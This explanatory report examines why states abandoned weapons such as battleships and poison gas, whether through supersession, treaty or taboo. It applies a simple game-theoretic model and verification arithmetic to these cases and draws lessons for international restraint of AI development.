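# Weapons given up because they were obsolete, weapons given up by agreement, and what both suggest for restraining AI

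## How a weapon comes to be given up

Armed forces have given up many weapons they once thought essential. No navy has a battleship in service. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1991 it and the Soviet Union each announced deep cuts in their short-range nuclear weapons. Most states have joined treaties that ban chemical weapons and anti-personnel landmines. Broadly, states have given up weapons either because something else did the job better or because rivals agreed to do without them. The two reasons are easy to confuse because both applied to some weapons.

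These old cases bear on a new argument over whether governments could slow the development of artificial intelligence. Rival states have long faced the question of whether they can hold back from something useful in military matters. According to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies (those developing the most capable models at a given time) called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

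That history is hard to interpret because we cannot tell from a weapon's absence today why it is absent. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects examples of technologies that people delayed, dropped or never built. One is the mechanised sawmill, which inventors and investors in England avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed it. Someone who knew only that England had no such mills would probably guess, wrongly, that the machines did not work or that a law forbade them.

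Maas thinks that mistakes of this kind make people too gloomy about restraint. People remember the weapons that armies built and the treaties that failed, but few remember "death dust", a radiological weapon that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, or the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a ten-gigaton bomb. When a state does turn down a promising weapon, people later tend to assume that it could never have worked.

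Political scientists have warned of the opposite mistake. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, borrows a rule from medical training that anyone who hears hoofbeats should think of a horse before a zebra. Applied to states, the rule means that anyone who sees them cooperating should first suspect that none of them had anything to gain by cheating. Both warnings are sound, so no general presumption will settle a case. Settling it requires looking at what the weapon was worth to its owners when they gave it up.

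### The ways a weapon disappears

A weapon is obsolete when it is no longer worth its cost. Often the cause is supersession, in which a better weapon takes over the same job, as the aircraft carrier took over the battleship's. The capability survives supersession. A navy that scraps battleships for carriers can sink ships at greater range than before, so the change does nothing for anyone who hoped for less naval power. But if defenders can defeat a costly weapon cheaply, its owner may drop it without replacing it.

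States also give up weapons that still work. In unilateral renunciation, one state does this without requiring others to do the same. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) mentions a small example, Germany's recall of its sawback bayonet during the First World War. The American renunciation of biological weapons is a much larger one. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, governments can carry out unilateral measures faster and more flexibly than treaties, but they usually do so without cooperative monitoring.

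Some unilateral steps are meant to prompt the other side to reciprocate. When President George H. W. Bush announced his nuclear cuts in September 1991, he also challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls the American measures "unilateral-reciprocal". They produced reciprocal cuts without a treaty. The promises had no legal force and included no means of verification, yet the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) credits them with the withdrawal of perhaps 17,000 weapons. Without verification, outsiders can't be sure of the count.

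Reciprocity means keeping to a limit because the other side does, and expecting it to abandon the limit if you do. It can operate between enemies in wartime. As Lamberth and Scharre tell it, Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared retaliation in kind, and for a while both air forces kept to military targets, relying on reciprocity rather than a treaty. Then, in August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. That error ended the restraint, because Britain responded by bombing Berlin and Hitler then ordered the Blitz.

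An arms control agreement is a binding or non-binding agreement between states that limits the development, production, possession or use of a weapon. It may restrict the weapon itself or its delivery system, meaning the aircraft, missile, gun or vessel that carries a warhead to its target. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control an oxymoron, because each party's decision to comply depends on what it believes the others will do. Verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, is therefore important. States can verify compliance using inspectors, satellites and spies.

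Any of these arrangements may be supported by a taboo, a shared belief that using a weapon is wrong in itself, whatever its military value. Taboos can be older than the treaties that express them. For example, Lamberth and Scharre trace the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons partly to ancient prohibitions on poison.

*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) treats unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as separate strategies for slowing an arms race. But several of these, as well as obsolescence, can contribute to the end of a single weapon, so a history that assigns each weapon one cause will get some of them wrong. Treaties limited the battleship from 1922, and the carrier later superseded it. The United States renounced biological weapons before an international treaty banned them in 1972.

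### A model with three quantities

A simplified arithmetic model, built for this report to compare cases, helps separate the causes. It describes two similar rivals that must each decide whether to keep a weapon.

A state that keeps the weapon gets V, the weapon's military value to it. A state that gives the weapon up gets S, the value of what the same money would buy instead. In either case, the state loses R if its rival keeps the weapon. The table gives one state's result under three sets of numbers.

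| Outcome for one state | V=10, S=12, R=7 | V=10, S=6, R=7 | V=10, S=2, R=5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps the weapon, the rival gives it up | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both keep it | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both give it up | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| It gives the weapon up, the rival keeps it | 5 | −1 | −3 |

With V=10 and S=12, the owner gives up the weapon whatever the rival does. If the rival gives it up, the owner gets 12 by giving it up and 10 by keeping it. If the rival keeps it, the owner gets 5 by giving it up and 3 by keeping it. The size of R does not affect the choice. States in this position may well sign a treaty, and they will keep it perfectly, but the treaty is not why they gave up the weapon. Oye calls a situation with no gain from defection Harmony.

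If S falls to 6, V minus S is 4, which is positive but smaller than R. Both sides do better with a joint limit (6 each) than when both keep the weapon (3 each). But a state that kept the weapon while the other gave it up would get 10, and the state that disarmed alone would get −1. This is the Prisoners' Dilemma, game theory's standard example of how two parties can each pursue their own interests and reach an outcome that both dislike.

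If V=10, S=2 and R=5, then V minus S is 8, which is more than R. Each state therefore prefers a world in which both have the weapon (5) to one in which neither does (2), so neither wants an agreement to give it up, however good the inspectors are. Oye calls this Deadlock and advises checking for it first when states fail to cooperate.

The amount of verification a deal needs also follows from the model. Suppose a state signs the limit but secretly keeps the weapon, and the rival detects this with probability p and takes its own weapon back up. The cheat expects V − pR, while an honest state gets S, so honesty is the better choice when p is greater than (V − S)/R. For V=10, S=6 and R=7, the rival needs more than a 4/7 chance, or about 57 percent, of catching a violation. No inspection is needed if V is below S, because the threshold is then negative. If V − S is greater than R, the threshold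 is above 1, and even certain detection would not make honesty the better choice.

Raising p carries a risk, because inspections thorough enough to expose cheating may also expose weaknesses that the inspecting side could exploit in a war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) builds a much fuller bargaining model around this tradeoff. It assumes throughout that the state would arm if there were no deal, and sets aside the other case as uninteresting. That is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but in explaining why a particular weapon vanished, the first possibility to rule out is that the state would not have armed even without a deal.

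The different routes change different quantities. Supersession raises S, because the same money now buys something better. A cheap defence lowers V, and so, in effect, does a taboo, by making the weapon politically damaging to use. A new enemy or the end of a rivalry can change both V and R. The same weapon can therefore be a fit subject for a treaty in one decade and be scrapped as obsolete in the next.

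The model treats V as the same whether or not the rival has the weapon, but some weapons are worth keeping mainly because the rival has them. Suppose V is 10 if the rival keeps the weapon but only 4 if it disarms, with S=6 and R=7 as before. If the rival disarms, a state does better to disarm too (6 against 4). If the rival keeps the weapon, the state does better to keep its own (3 against −1). Oye describes this pattern as a Stag Hunt, after hunters who all eat well if everyone helps trap a stag, but who chase rabbits if they doubt the others will help. States in this position need assurance that the rival will disarm more than they need policing, which may be one reason reciprocal cuts sometimes work without inspectors.

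Nobody can measure V, S or R with any precision, and generals, ministers and treasuries often disagree about them. States also don't always act on their own valuations. Maas, for example, attributes delays in India's nuclear weapons programme to political or bureaucratic infighting. The numbers are useful only for sorting cases.

### A test in two parts

For each weapon that states have given up, we can ask whether they would have kept it without an agreement and whether they took it up again once circumstances changed.

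The case for asking the opening question comes from *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). The paper responds to scholars who found that states generally comply with treaties, with little enforcement, and who concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues accept the finding but reject the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose their treaties, and Downs and colleagues argue that most treaties require only modest departures from what the parties would have done anyway.

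They call the size of that departure the depth of cooperation, and show why it matters with an example of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts the tariffs by 5 percent survives if cheating brings two periods of punishment, but even permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent. Deep agreements are therefore much harder to maintain than shallow ones, and a good record with shallow agreements is little evidence that deep ones would last.

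A treaty's depth depends on what states would have done without it, which can only be estimated crudely. Downs and colleagues suggest starting from the position at signature, or projecting the trend of the years before. If an army was already scrapping a weapon before the talks began, the treaty probably deserves little of the credit. States that stayed outside the agreement offer another clue, because if they kept the weapon and went on buying it, it still had value. The comparison is imperfect, since states often stay out because they need the weapon more than others do.

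Asking whether the weapon stayed away guards against a different error, which is to trust a limit that has held for decades only because nobody had a reason to break it. When a war starts, a rival rises or a new technology makes the weapon cheaper, V, S and R all shift. A reversal occurs when a state brings back a weapon it had given up or leaves the agreement that limited it. Supersession can also be reversed, if the replacement disappoints or the old weapon becomes useful for something new. An agreement that later collapses may still have worked if, for twenty years, it kept states from holding a weapon they wanted.

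### Capability restraint

Capability restraint, a term from *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025), means limiting or steering the development of more capable AI when safety requires it. It covers one developer's decision to wait, mutual commitments between rivals, limits on compute (the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models) and a worldwide pause.

The prospects for restraining AI depend partly on why states gave up weapons in the past. If they gave up nearly all of them because a substitute had become more useful, there are few precedents for an agreement to forgo powerful AI, and people who fear such systems might do better to look for a safer technology that does the same work. If states have also given up weapons that they still wanted, it is worth studying how they reassured and checked on each other. Powerful AI would be harder to give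 up than most weapons because it is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and a state that held back could lose benefits across its whole economy as well as in war. Restraint might still be rational. Carlsmith argues that a state that fears catastrophe from its own AI may prefer to go slowly as long as its rival does, which would make the race a Stag Hunt.

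## Battleships

A battleship was a heavily armoured warship built around a few very large guns, and its main job was to destroy other battleships. A navy that could do this, or keep the enemy's battleships in port, was free to blockade the enemy's coast and move its own troops and cargo by sea. Mines and torpedoes could sink a battleship, but smaller ships could not expect to win a gunfight with one. A larger hull could carry thicker armour and heavier guns, which fired further and pierced more armour. Battleships therefore grew quickly, as each new ship gave rival navies a reason to build a bigger one.

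Governments limited battleships by treaty from 1922 to 1936, while navies still wanted them badly. Most navies gave them up only in the two decades after 1940, when no treaty applied and aircraft had taken over most of their work.

### The Washington and London treaties

The First World War removed Germany as a naval rival, but the United States, Japan and Britain kept building warships. The US Congress had authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers in 1916. A battlecruiser had a battleship's guns but usually gave up some armour for speed. Japan planned to have eight modern ships of each kind, and its navy was taking nearly a third of the government's budget. Britain was heavily in debt, but it ordered four enormous battlecruisers in October 1921 to avoid falling behind.

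The next month the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). He listed what each navy should scrap. In February 1922 five powers signed a treaty that capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships and, separately, of its aircraft carriers.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
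|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The parties also agreed to stop building capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions, including two new battleships for Britain. The United States gave up eleven unfinished capital ships. One of them, the *Washington*, was about three-quarters complete when the navy sank it as a target in 1924.

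The race of 1921 fits the Prisoners' Dilemma best of the patterns in the earlier model, because all three governments preferred a joint stop to an unlimited race but none would stop alone. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but the number of battleships was easy to verify because each took years to build on a slipway, in a yard that employed thousands of people, and nobody could hide an extra one. Size was easier to lie about, and the two battleships Italy laid down in 1934 came out more than 5,000 tons over the limit.

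Under another clause, each navy could convert two of the capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States converted two battlecruisers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. Japan converted the battlecruiser *Akagi* and the battleship *Kaga*, both of which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. In 1922 admirals wanted carriers mainly for scouting and for spotting where shells fell, and few saw them as rivals to the battleship. But the treaty left navies with large, fast hulls and a generous carrier allowance when they could not spend the money on battleships, which probably hastened the battleship's replacement by the carrier.

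Competition also moved into cruisers, which the Washington treaty limited in size but not in number. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 therefore capped the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the three largest navies. It also extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 and cut capital ships to 15 each for the United States and Britain and 9 for Japan. Many Japanese officers found the ratio humiliating. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi had accepted the treaty over the objections of his naval staff. A nationalist shot him in November 1930, and he died the following year.

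Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a second conference in London when the others refused it parity. The United States, Britain and France then signed a second London treaty, which reduced the largest permitted gun to 14 inches. They didn't trust Japan to match this, so they included a clause that restored the 16-inch limit if Japan stayed out. Japan did, so the 16-inch limit returned, and in 1938 they also raised the limit on each battleship's displacement to 45,000 tons.

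Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the Washington treaty expired. In November of that year Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The United States completed ten new battleships between 1941 and 1944.

This rush to build is good evidence that the treaties had held back something that navies wanted, which is what Downs and colleagues mean by depth. That depth is easy to exaggerate, though, because legislatures in the 1920s were unwilling to pay for everything that admirals had planned in 1916. For most of the treaty period, the United States did not even build all the cruisers and carriers it was entitled to. Even without a treaty, some of the ships that Hughes offered to scrap would probably have been cancelled to save money. The treaties also aimed to limit how many battleships each country had, not to abolish them,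 and all five signatories still had some when the limits ended. They achieved about fifteen years in which the largest navies built far fewer battleships than they had intended.

### Aircraft take over the job

The main argument for the carrier was its range. The 16-inch guns of the best American battleships could fire a shell about 24 miles, and no battleship ever hit a moving ship at much more than 15 miles. By 1941 a carrier's aircraft could attack a fleet 200 miles away.

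Three attacks showed the public that aircraft could sink or disable battleships. On the night of 11 November 1940, 21 British biplanes from the carrier *Illustrious* attacked the Italian fleet in harbour at Taranto and put three of its six battleships out of action, one of them permanently. On 7 December 1941, about 350 aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor, sinking four American battleships and damaging four more. Three days later, Japanese aircraft found the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* at sea off Malaya without fighter cover and sank both in an afternoon. The *Prince of Wales* was one of two battleships Britain had laid down on the first day after the treaty expired.

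Taranto, Pearl Harbor and the sinking of the *Prince of Wales* and the *Repulse* are weaker evidence than they seem that carriers had surpassed battleships. The ships at Taranto and Pearl Harbor were at anchor rather than on the open sea, and the bombers that sank the other two ships flew from airfields near Saigon, not from carriers.

In the *Journal of Military History*, James FitzSimonds argues more broadly that carrier aircraft could not reliably sink or even damage battleships at sea or in a well-guarded port, and that battleships remained central to naval power in the Pacific into 1944 and 1945. Carrier aircraft alone sank very few battleships, all of them late in the war, when the Americans had an enormous advantage. The *Musashi*, sister ship of the *Yamato*, sank in October 1944 only after around 250 aircraft had attacked her over several hours. FitzSimonds concludes that Japanese,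 American and British admirals could have used their battleships more aggressively, even where the enemy controlled the air.

Robert Farley, who writes on naval affairs, replied to FitzSimonds in The Diplomat's *Rethinking the Technological Story of the Pacific Theater*. He agrees that both sides should probably have risked their battleships more in the Solomon Islands, and that in 1942 and 1943 carrier aircraft could have damaged the two giant Japanese ships but not destroyed them. But he thinks the argument goes too far, because an aircraft that only damages a battleship can leave it vulnerable to other attackers. In May 1941, for example, a torpedo from a carrier biplane jammed the rudder of the German battleship *Bismarck*, and British battleships caught up with her the next morning.

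Farley also points out that battleships had almost no ability to sink the carriers that threatened them. Two German battleships did sink the British carrier *Glorious* off Norway in 1940, but the carrier had no aircraft on patrol and the battleships got within range. A carrier with scouts in the air could usually find a battleship long before the battleship could open fire.

Farley then asks why everybody stopped building battleships if they were still central to controlling the sea. The United States abandoned two under construction when the war ended. Britain finished one, the *Vanguard*, in 1946 and cancelled the class that was to follow. France completed the *Jean Bart* but never brought her into full service, and Soviet plans for new battleships ended when Stalin died.

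This is the hardest of Farley's points for FitzSimonds to answer, and Farley could have started it earlier. The US Navy suspended five even larger battleships in 1942 and cancelled them the next year, in the middle of the Pacific war, and went on to complete 24 *Essex*-class fleet carriers. No treaty required it to cancel the battleships, and it had more money than any navy in history. FitzSimonds may well be right that battleships were hard to sink and that admirals were too timid with them. But a ship that is hard to sink can still be a poor purchase if the same steel and sailors would do more in another kind of ship.

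### How the Royal Navy let its battleships go

In *The truth behind the demise of the Royal Navy battleship*, Benbow disputes nearly all of the popular account that the British navy clung to its battleships out of sentiment until politicians took them away.

After 1945 the Soviet Union was building powerful *Sverdlov*-class cruisers, and the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, expected them to raid Atlantic shipping as German warships had done. Its planners accepted that carrier aircraft would eventually deal with such raiders. But the aircraft of the late 1940s were badly limited in darkness and storms, which would both be common in a war in northern waters. The navy remembered December 1943, when the battleship *Duke of York* led the force that sank the German *Scharnhorst* in the Arctic, at night and in a gale that no aircraft could have fought in.

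Exercises supported the same conclusion for some years. In a 1953 NATO exercise, also held in a gale, an American carrier sent aircraft to attack a cruiser playing the enemy, but they attacked the *Vanguard*, which was on their own side. The umpires were lenient and ruled that the aircraft had missed, and the *Vanguard* went on to catch the cruiser.

The Admiralty said it wanted a few battleships as insurance for a limited time, and Benbow's figures suggest that it meant this. The navy ended the war with 17 capital ships and had disposed of 12 of them by 1949. It then planned to keep one battleship active and four in reserve, alongside seven active carriers and another four in reserve. When the Korean War brought extra money in 1950, the admirals spent none of it on modernising battleships and bought anti-submarine frigates and minesweepers instead. These choices are better evidence than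 the Admiralty's memoranda, since any service can write a plausible case for ships it likes.

Any sentimental attachment to the battleships was in the cabinet rather than the navy. In 1953 the Admiralty proposed scrapping the four battleships in reserve, and Prime Minister Winston Churchill objected. Ministers also pressed the navy to return the *Vanguard* to active service after a refit, but the admirals preferred two cruisers. The admirals got their way only after Churchill retired in 1955, and they assigned the sailors the *Vanguard* would have needed to a guided-missile trials ship and two frigates. The navy scrapped the *Vanguard* in 1960.

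Benbow concludes that the navy gave up the battleship because other weapons could do its work better. The timing fits this explanation somewhat loosely. The Buccaneer, the strike aircraft the navy wanted to use against the *Sverdlov* cruisers, reached its squadrons only after the *Vanguard* had gone to the breakers, and the Admiralty had tried to get rid of the other four battleships years earlier. It was short of sailors and money, and it worried more about submarines and mines than about cruisers. In the terms of the earlier model, S rose above V before V had fallen very far. The replacement did not have to be fully ready, as long as the navy expected it to arrive and had better uses for the crews in the meantime.

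### The Iowa class returns, twice

The United States kept its battleships much longer. According to The Diplomat, it had 25 at the end of the war, 17 by 1950 (counting those in reserve) and four by the early 1960s. The last four were the *Iowa*-class ships *Iowa*, *New Jersey*, *Missouri* and *Wisconsin*, completed in 1943 and 1944.

The US Navy repeatedly brought its Iowa-class battleships back into service. All four bombarded the coast in the Korean War, and the *New Jersey* did the same off Vietnam in 1968 and 1969. In the 1980s the Reagan administration, which wanted a 600-ship fleet, brought all four out of reserve again and added Tomahawk cruise missiles, which could reach targets hundreds of miles inland. Supporters pointed out that modernising a battleship cost about as much as building a new frigate. The *Missouri* and the *Wisconsin* fired both missiles and guns at Iraqi forces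 in 1991. The navy retired the *Missouri*, the last of the four, in March 1992.

The return of the *Iowas* hardly counts as a reversal of obsolescence, because there were no enemy battleships for them to fight. In Korea and Vietnam they did a secondary job that carriers had never quite taken over, firing large numbers of cheap, heavy shells at the coast in any weather. In the 1980s they were also convenient platforms for a new missile. The US Marines valued the shelling enough that Congress made the navy keep two of the ships available for reactivation into the 2000s. The ships were cheap only because taxpayers had already paid for the hulls, and each needed a crew of about 1,500. No country has laid down a new battleship since the Second World War.

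### The Trump class

On 22 December 2025, President Donald Trump proposed a "Trump class" of battleships, which he called the centrepiece of a new "Golden Fleet". He unveiled a picture of the first ship, the USS *Defiant*, at his Mar-a-Lago estate. *China calls Trump battleship ‘easier target’ amid mixed US reception* (Sisk, 2026) reported mockery from China and doubts among analysts. Some thought that the ship might never be realistic and that Trump's real aim was to spur American shipbuilders into action.

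Whether the *Defiant* would really be a battleship depends on which features defined the old ones. The design that the navy published in December 2025 relied mainly on missiles, some of them hypersonic, and also included an experimental electromagnetic gun and lasers. The ship would displace more than 35,000 tons, about the limit set by the Washington treaty. The navy later decided to make it nuclear-powered, and the navy's top officer told a House subcommittee that the ship would use the same reactor as the newest aircraft carriers, according to Defense Daily's *HAC-D Lawmakers Skeptical Of Battleship; CNO Says Will Use Ford Reactor*.

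Battleships had to be big because guns with more range and power needed bigger ships. A 16-inch gun needs a huge hull to absorb the recoil, and only a huge hull could carry armour thick enough to stop enemy shells. Missiles don't need such a large ship, and a Tomahawk flies just as far from a destroyer as from a battleship. Benbow notes that the British Admiralty was already investing in anti-ship missiles in the 1940s and 1950s, partly because they might give much smaller vessels a battleship's firepower.

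A very large missile ship still has some advantages. It can carry more missiles, and wider ones, and generate more electricity for lasers and radar. But a navy could spread the same missiles over several smaller ships, and the enemy would then have to find and sink all of them. Shephard Media's *Funding for the future US Navy Trump-class battleship sparks controversy in Congress* reports that several lawmakers have objected to the battleship for this reason, since the navy currently distributes its forces.

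The ships most like the *Defiant* are probably the Soviet *Kirov* class of the 1980s, huge nuclear-powered missile ships that Western analysts often called battlecruisers. Under the Washington treaty, any warship other than a carrier counted as a capital ship if it displaced more than 10,000 tons. The *Defiant* would qualify, but so would the US Navy's three *Zumwalt*-class destroyers, which are not considered battleships. The plan revives the battleship's name, size and perhaps prestige, but the reason navies once had to build such large ships no longer applies.

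The other difficulty is the price. According to Defense Daily's *Navy Pushes Billions To Buy First Battleship In 2028 With Aggressive Schedule*, the navy planned to buy the first ship in 2028 for about $17 billion, on top of money for early parts, and to spend at least $43.5 billion on three ships over five years. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs for Congress, expects the ships to cost more. Its report *The Navy's New Battleship Program* (2026, corrected in August) puts the first ship at about $23 billion and the next 14 at an average of $18 billion each, or about $275 billion for 15 ships through 2056. Under the navy's plan, shipyards would also have to more than double their output of large surface warships, measured by tonnage, by 2035.

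For 2027 the administration asked for $1 billion to start buying parts and $837 million for research and development. Members of both parties in Congress had doubts well before the November elections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan headwinds buffet $1B ‘anomaly’ for Trump battleship* (2026) reported in July that three Republican-led defence committees had criticised the plan to buy parts before the navy had finished the design. House appropriators included the $1 billion in their bill but complained that the navy had not settled what the ship was for or formally compared it with the alternatives. The House's defence policy bill would have forbidden a contract for the first ship until the navy secretary certified that its weapons were mature enough, and the Senate's version left the money out.

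These were mostly complaints about timing, and a programme can survive them. The November elections hurt the battleship's prospects more, because Democrats won control of both houses from January 2027 and their leaders on defence oppose the ship outright. *眼看“特朗普”级战列舰项目要黄，美政府紧急提拨款申请* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's *Global Times* that draws on American reports, quotes Adam Smith, the Democrat likely to lead the House Armed Services Committee. Smith wants a mix of advanced systems and cheap, expendable ones instead of a fleet of nuclear-powered battleships.

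Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee had by then taken a similar position on funding. According to Chen, their spending bill removed the $1 billion and left about $80 million for design work. The summary in the committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $47.2 billion for munitions and $42 billion for shipbuilding, but does not include the battleship among the vessels it names. The committee did add $250 million for the nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile, one of the weapons the navy had planned to put on the *Defiant*.

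On 23 November the White House tried again, asking Congress to include authority to start buying the battleship in the next stopgap spending bill and warning that without it the ship would cost more and arrive late (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*). Existing funding runs out on 11 December 2026. *Some of Trump's defense priorities are likely to die* (Walsh, 2026) describes opposition in both the outgoing and incoming Congresses.

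No treaty prohibits this ship. If Congress cancels it, party politics and the president's name on the class will have played some part. But the senators who cut its funding were Republicans, and they wanted the money for missiles and other ships. The Admiralty made much the same choice in 1955, when it preferred two frigates and a missile trials ship to the *Vanguard*.

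## Chemical weapons

Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War, and many people expected the next war to be worse. But the great powers fought the Second World War almost without gas, and in 1993 they agreed to destroy their chemical weapons. Nothing replaced gas as clearly as the aircraft carrier replaced the battleship, so scholars have looked for other reasons why countries gave it up. Some think gas was never very effective, some that each side feared the other would use it in return, and some that people came to find it unacceptable.

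These are mainly reasons not to use gas. Giving up the stockpiles was a separate decision that came much later. In the 1980s the United States still owned more than 30,000 tons of chemical agents, although it had not used a lethal agent in battle since 1918.

### The agreements of 1899 and 1925

In 1899, at a peace conference in The Hague, governments agreed not to fire projectiles designed to spread poisonous gas, which nobody had built yet. According to Price and Tannenwald in *Norms and Deterrence*, delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it would not matter much. Mattox (2020) notes in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* that the ban stopped applying in a war as soon as a country that had not signed it joined the fighting, and that the United States never ratified it.

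The ban failed in the First World War. France tried tear gas grenades in August 1914, Germany fired shells filled with irritants that autumn, and in April 1915 German troops released a cloud of chlorine at Ypres in Belgium. Germany argued that this did not break the declaration, which covered only projectiles, because its soldiers had opened canisters by hand. Britain answered with chlorine a few months later. By 1918 the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells, yet gas killed only about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, conclude that gas had little effect on the war's outcome.

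The Washington conference that limited battleships also considered gas. A subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating it like any other weapon, but Charles Evans Hughes pushed through a complete ban on its use. The treaty containing the ban never took effect because France did not ratify it, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 included the same prohibition. Price and Tannenwald give the gas lobby some of the credit. After the war, chemical companies seeking tariffs and military gas departments seeking budgets had wildly exaggerated what gas could do to cities, which frightened the public into supporting a ban.

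The Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of chemical weapons but not their production or possession. Many states also reserved the right to respond with gas if attacked with it, so in practice they had promised only not to use it first. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

The military historian Bret Devereaux argues in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* that modern armies gave up gas because it does not work well enough. He cites the biologist Matthew Meselson's point that soldiers can protect themselves from gas far more easily than from the same weight of high explosive. Nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb, but Devereaux puts the cost of a modern gas mask and suit at $500 to $600 per soldier, less than the price of a rifle.

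Devereaux then borrows the idea of a "modern system" of fighting from the political scientist Stephen Biddle. Troops who fight this way survive by staying hidden and win by moving faster than the enemy can react, with junior officers making many of the decisions. Gas suits them badly because it contaminates the ground they need to advance through. They also don't need it against weaker armies, which they can already beat with ordinary weapons. That leaves gas to weak armies fighting each other or terrorising civilians, and Devereaux finds that these cases account for most of its use since 1918.

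In the terms of the earlier model, Devereaux argues that S is larger than V. Gas can kill, but an army does more damage by spending the same money on shells. As evidence, he points out that the United States and Russia stayed out of the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, yet both set about destroying their chemical weapons. He infers that great powers ban a weapon only once they have no use for it, and that gas would return if someone found an agent that defeated masks and suits.

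Devereaux probably slightly understates how useful gas is. Masks are cheap, but fighting in them is exhausting, and the threat of gas alone can keep troops in suits and sealed vehicles for long periods. Price and Tannenwald note that military staffs have rated gas favourably many times and that the long argument over its value was never settled. Devereaux replies, in effect, that the superpowers looked for a good use for gas throughout the Cold War and didn't find one.

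According to the retaliation explanation, gas might help an army if its enemy had none. But when both sides have gas, they end up fighting in masks and neither gains much. Scharre and Lamberth call this "mutual assured suffering".

The political scientist Richard Price thinks neither account is enough without a taboo against gas. He argues that gas became a mark of uncivilised warfare, partly through historical accidents in 1899 and the 1920s, and that each decade of non-use made it harder to treat as an ordinary weapon. According to the summary of his view in BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, the public grew used to pictures of bombed civilians but never to pictures of gassed ones.

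All three accounts predict that a rich army will not use its gas against a well-protected enemy, so testing them against each other requires cases in which gas would have helped.

| Situation | If only usefulness matters | If fear of retaliation matters | If the taboo matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas would help and the enemy cannot reply in kind | The army uses it | The army uses it | The army holds back |
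| Gas would help but the enemy can reply in kind | The army uses it | The army holds back | The army holds back |
| A state has used gas | It has little reason to deny it | It has little reason to deny it | It denies it or makes excuses |

### The Second World War

All the major powers had chemical weapons during the Second World War, and Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Apart from a few incidents in Poland, their armies did not use gas against each other. Japan used it against China, which had none. Germany murdered millions of people in the Holocaust, many of them in gas chambers, so humane concern does not explain why it held back on the battlefield.

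The contrast between China and everywhere else is what we would expect if the threat of retaliation mattered. Germany's failure to use its nerve agents also fits this explanation. They were far deadlier than anything the Allies had, and the Allies did not know about them. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons* (2018) suggests that they might have changed the course of the war. But German experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve agents too, so fear of retaliation could deter Germany even though the Allies could not have retaliated in kind.

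Devereaux doubts that retaliation mattered so much. By 1941 both sides were fighting for survival and already killing civilians on an enormous scale, and he can't believe that Stalin, with German troops outside Moscow, would have held back a weapon he thought could win. His argument is plausible, but Soviet troops would also have suffered badly if Germany had retaliated.

Price and Tannenwald also question the retaliation argument, asking why governments should have feared gas attacks more than incendiary raids or submarine attacks on merchant ships, which also invited retaliation but went ahead anyway. They think the taboo made the difference by marking gas use as a limit that governments might respect.

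A simpler answer combines retaliation with Devereaux's argument. Suppose V is what an army gains by using gas and S is what it would gain by using ordinary shells instead. Victims notice a gas attack immediately, so detection is almost certain, and an army does better not to use gas whenever V − S is smaller than R, the harm from the enemy's gas. If gas is only slightly better than shells, even a modest threat of retaliation is enough. The prospect of retaliation did not stop air commanders from bombing cities because they believed, wrongly, that bombing could end a war in weeks.

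The taboo still helps explain why gas was not used. The usual histories of the war also mention that armies were unprepared to fight with gas, and Price and Tannenwald reasonably ask why. They answer that officers and politicians disliked it and had kept it out of normal planning since 1918. The Geneva Protocol also gave enemies an obvious limit. "No gas" is a much easier rule to follow in wartime than a limit on the amount or kind of bombing.

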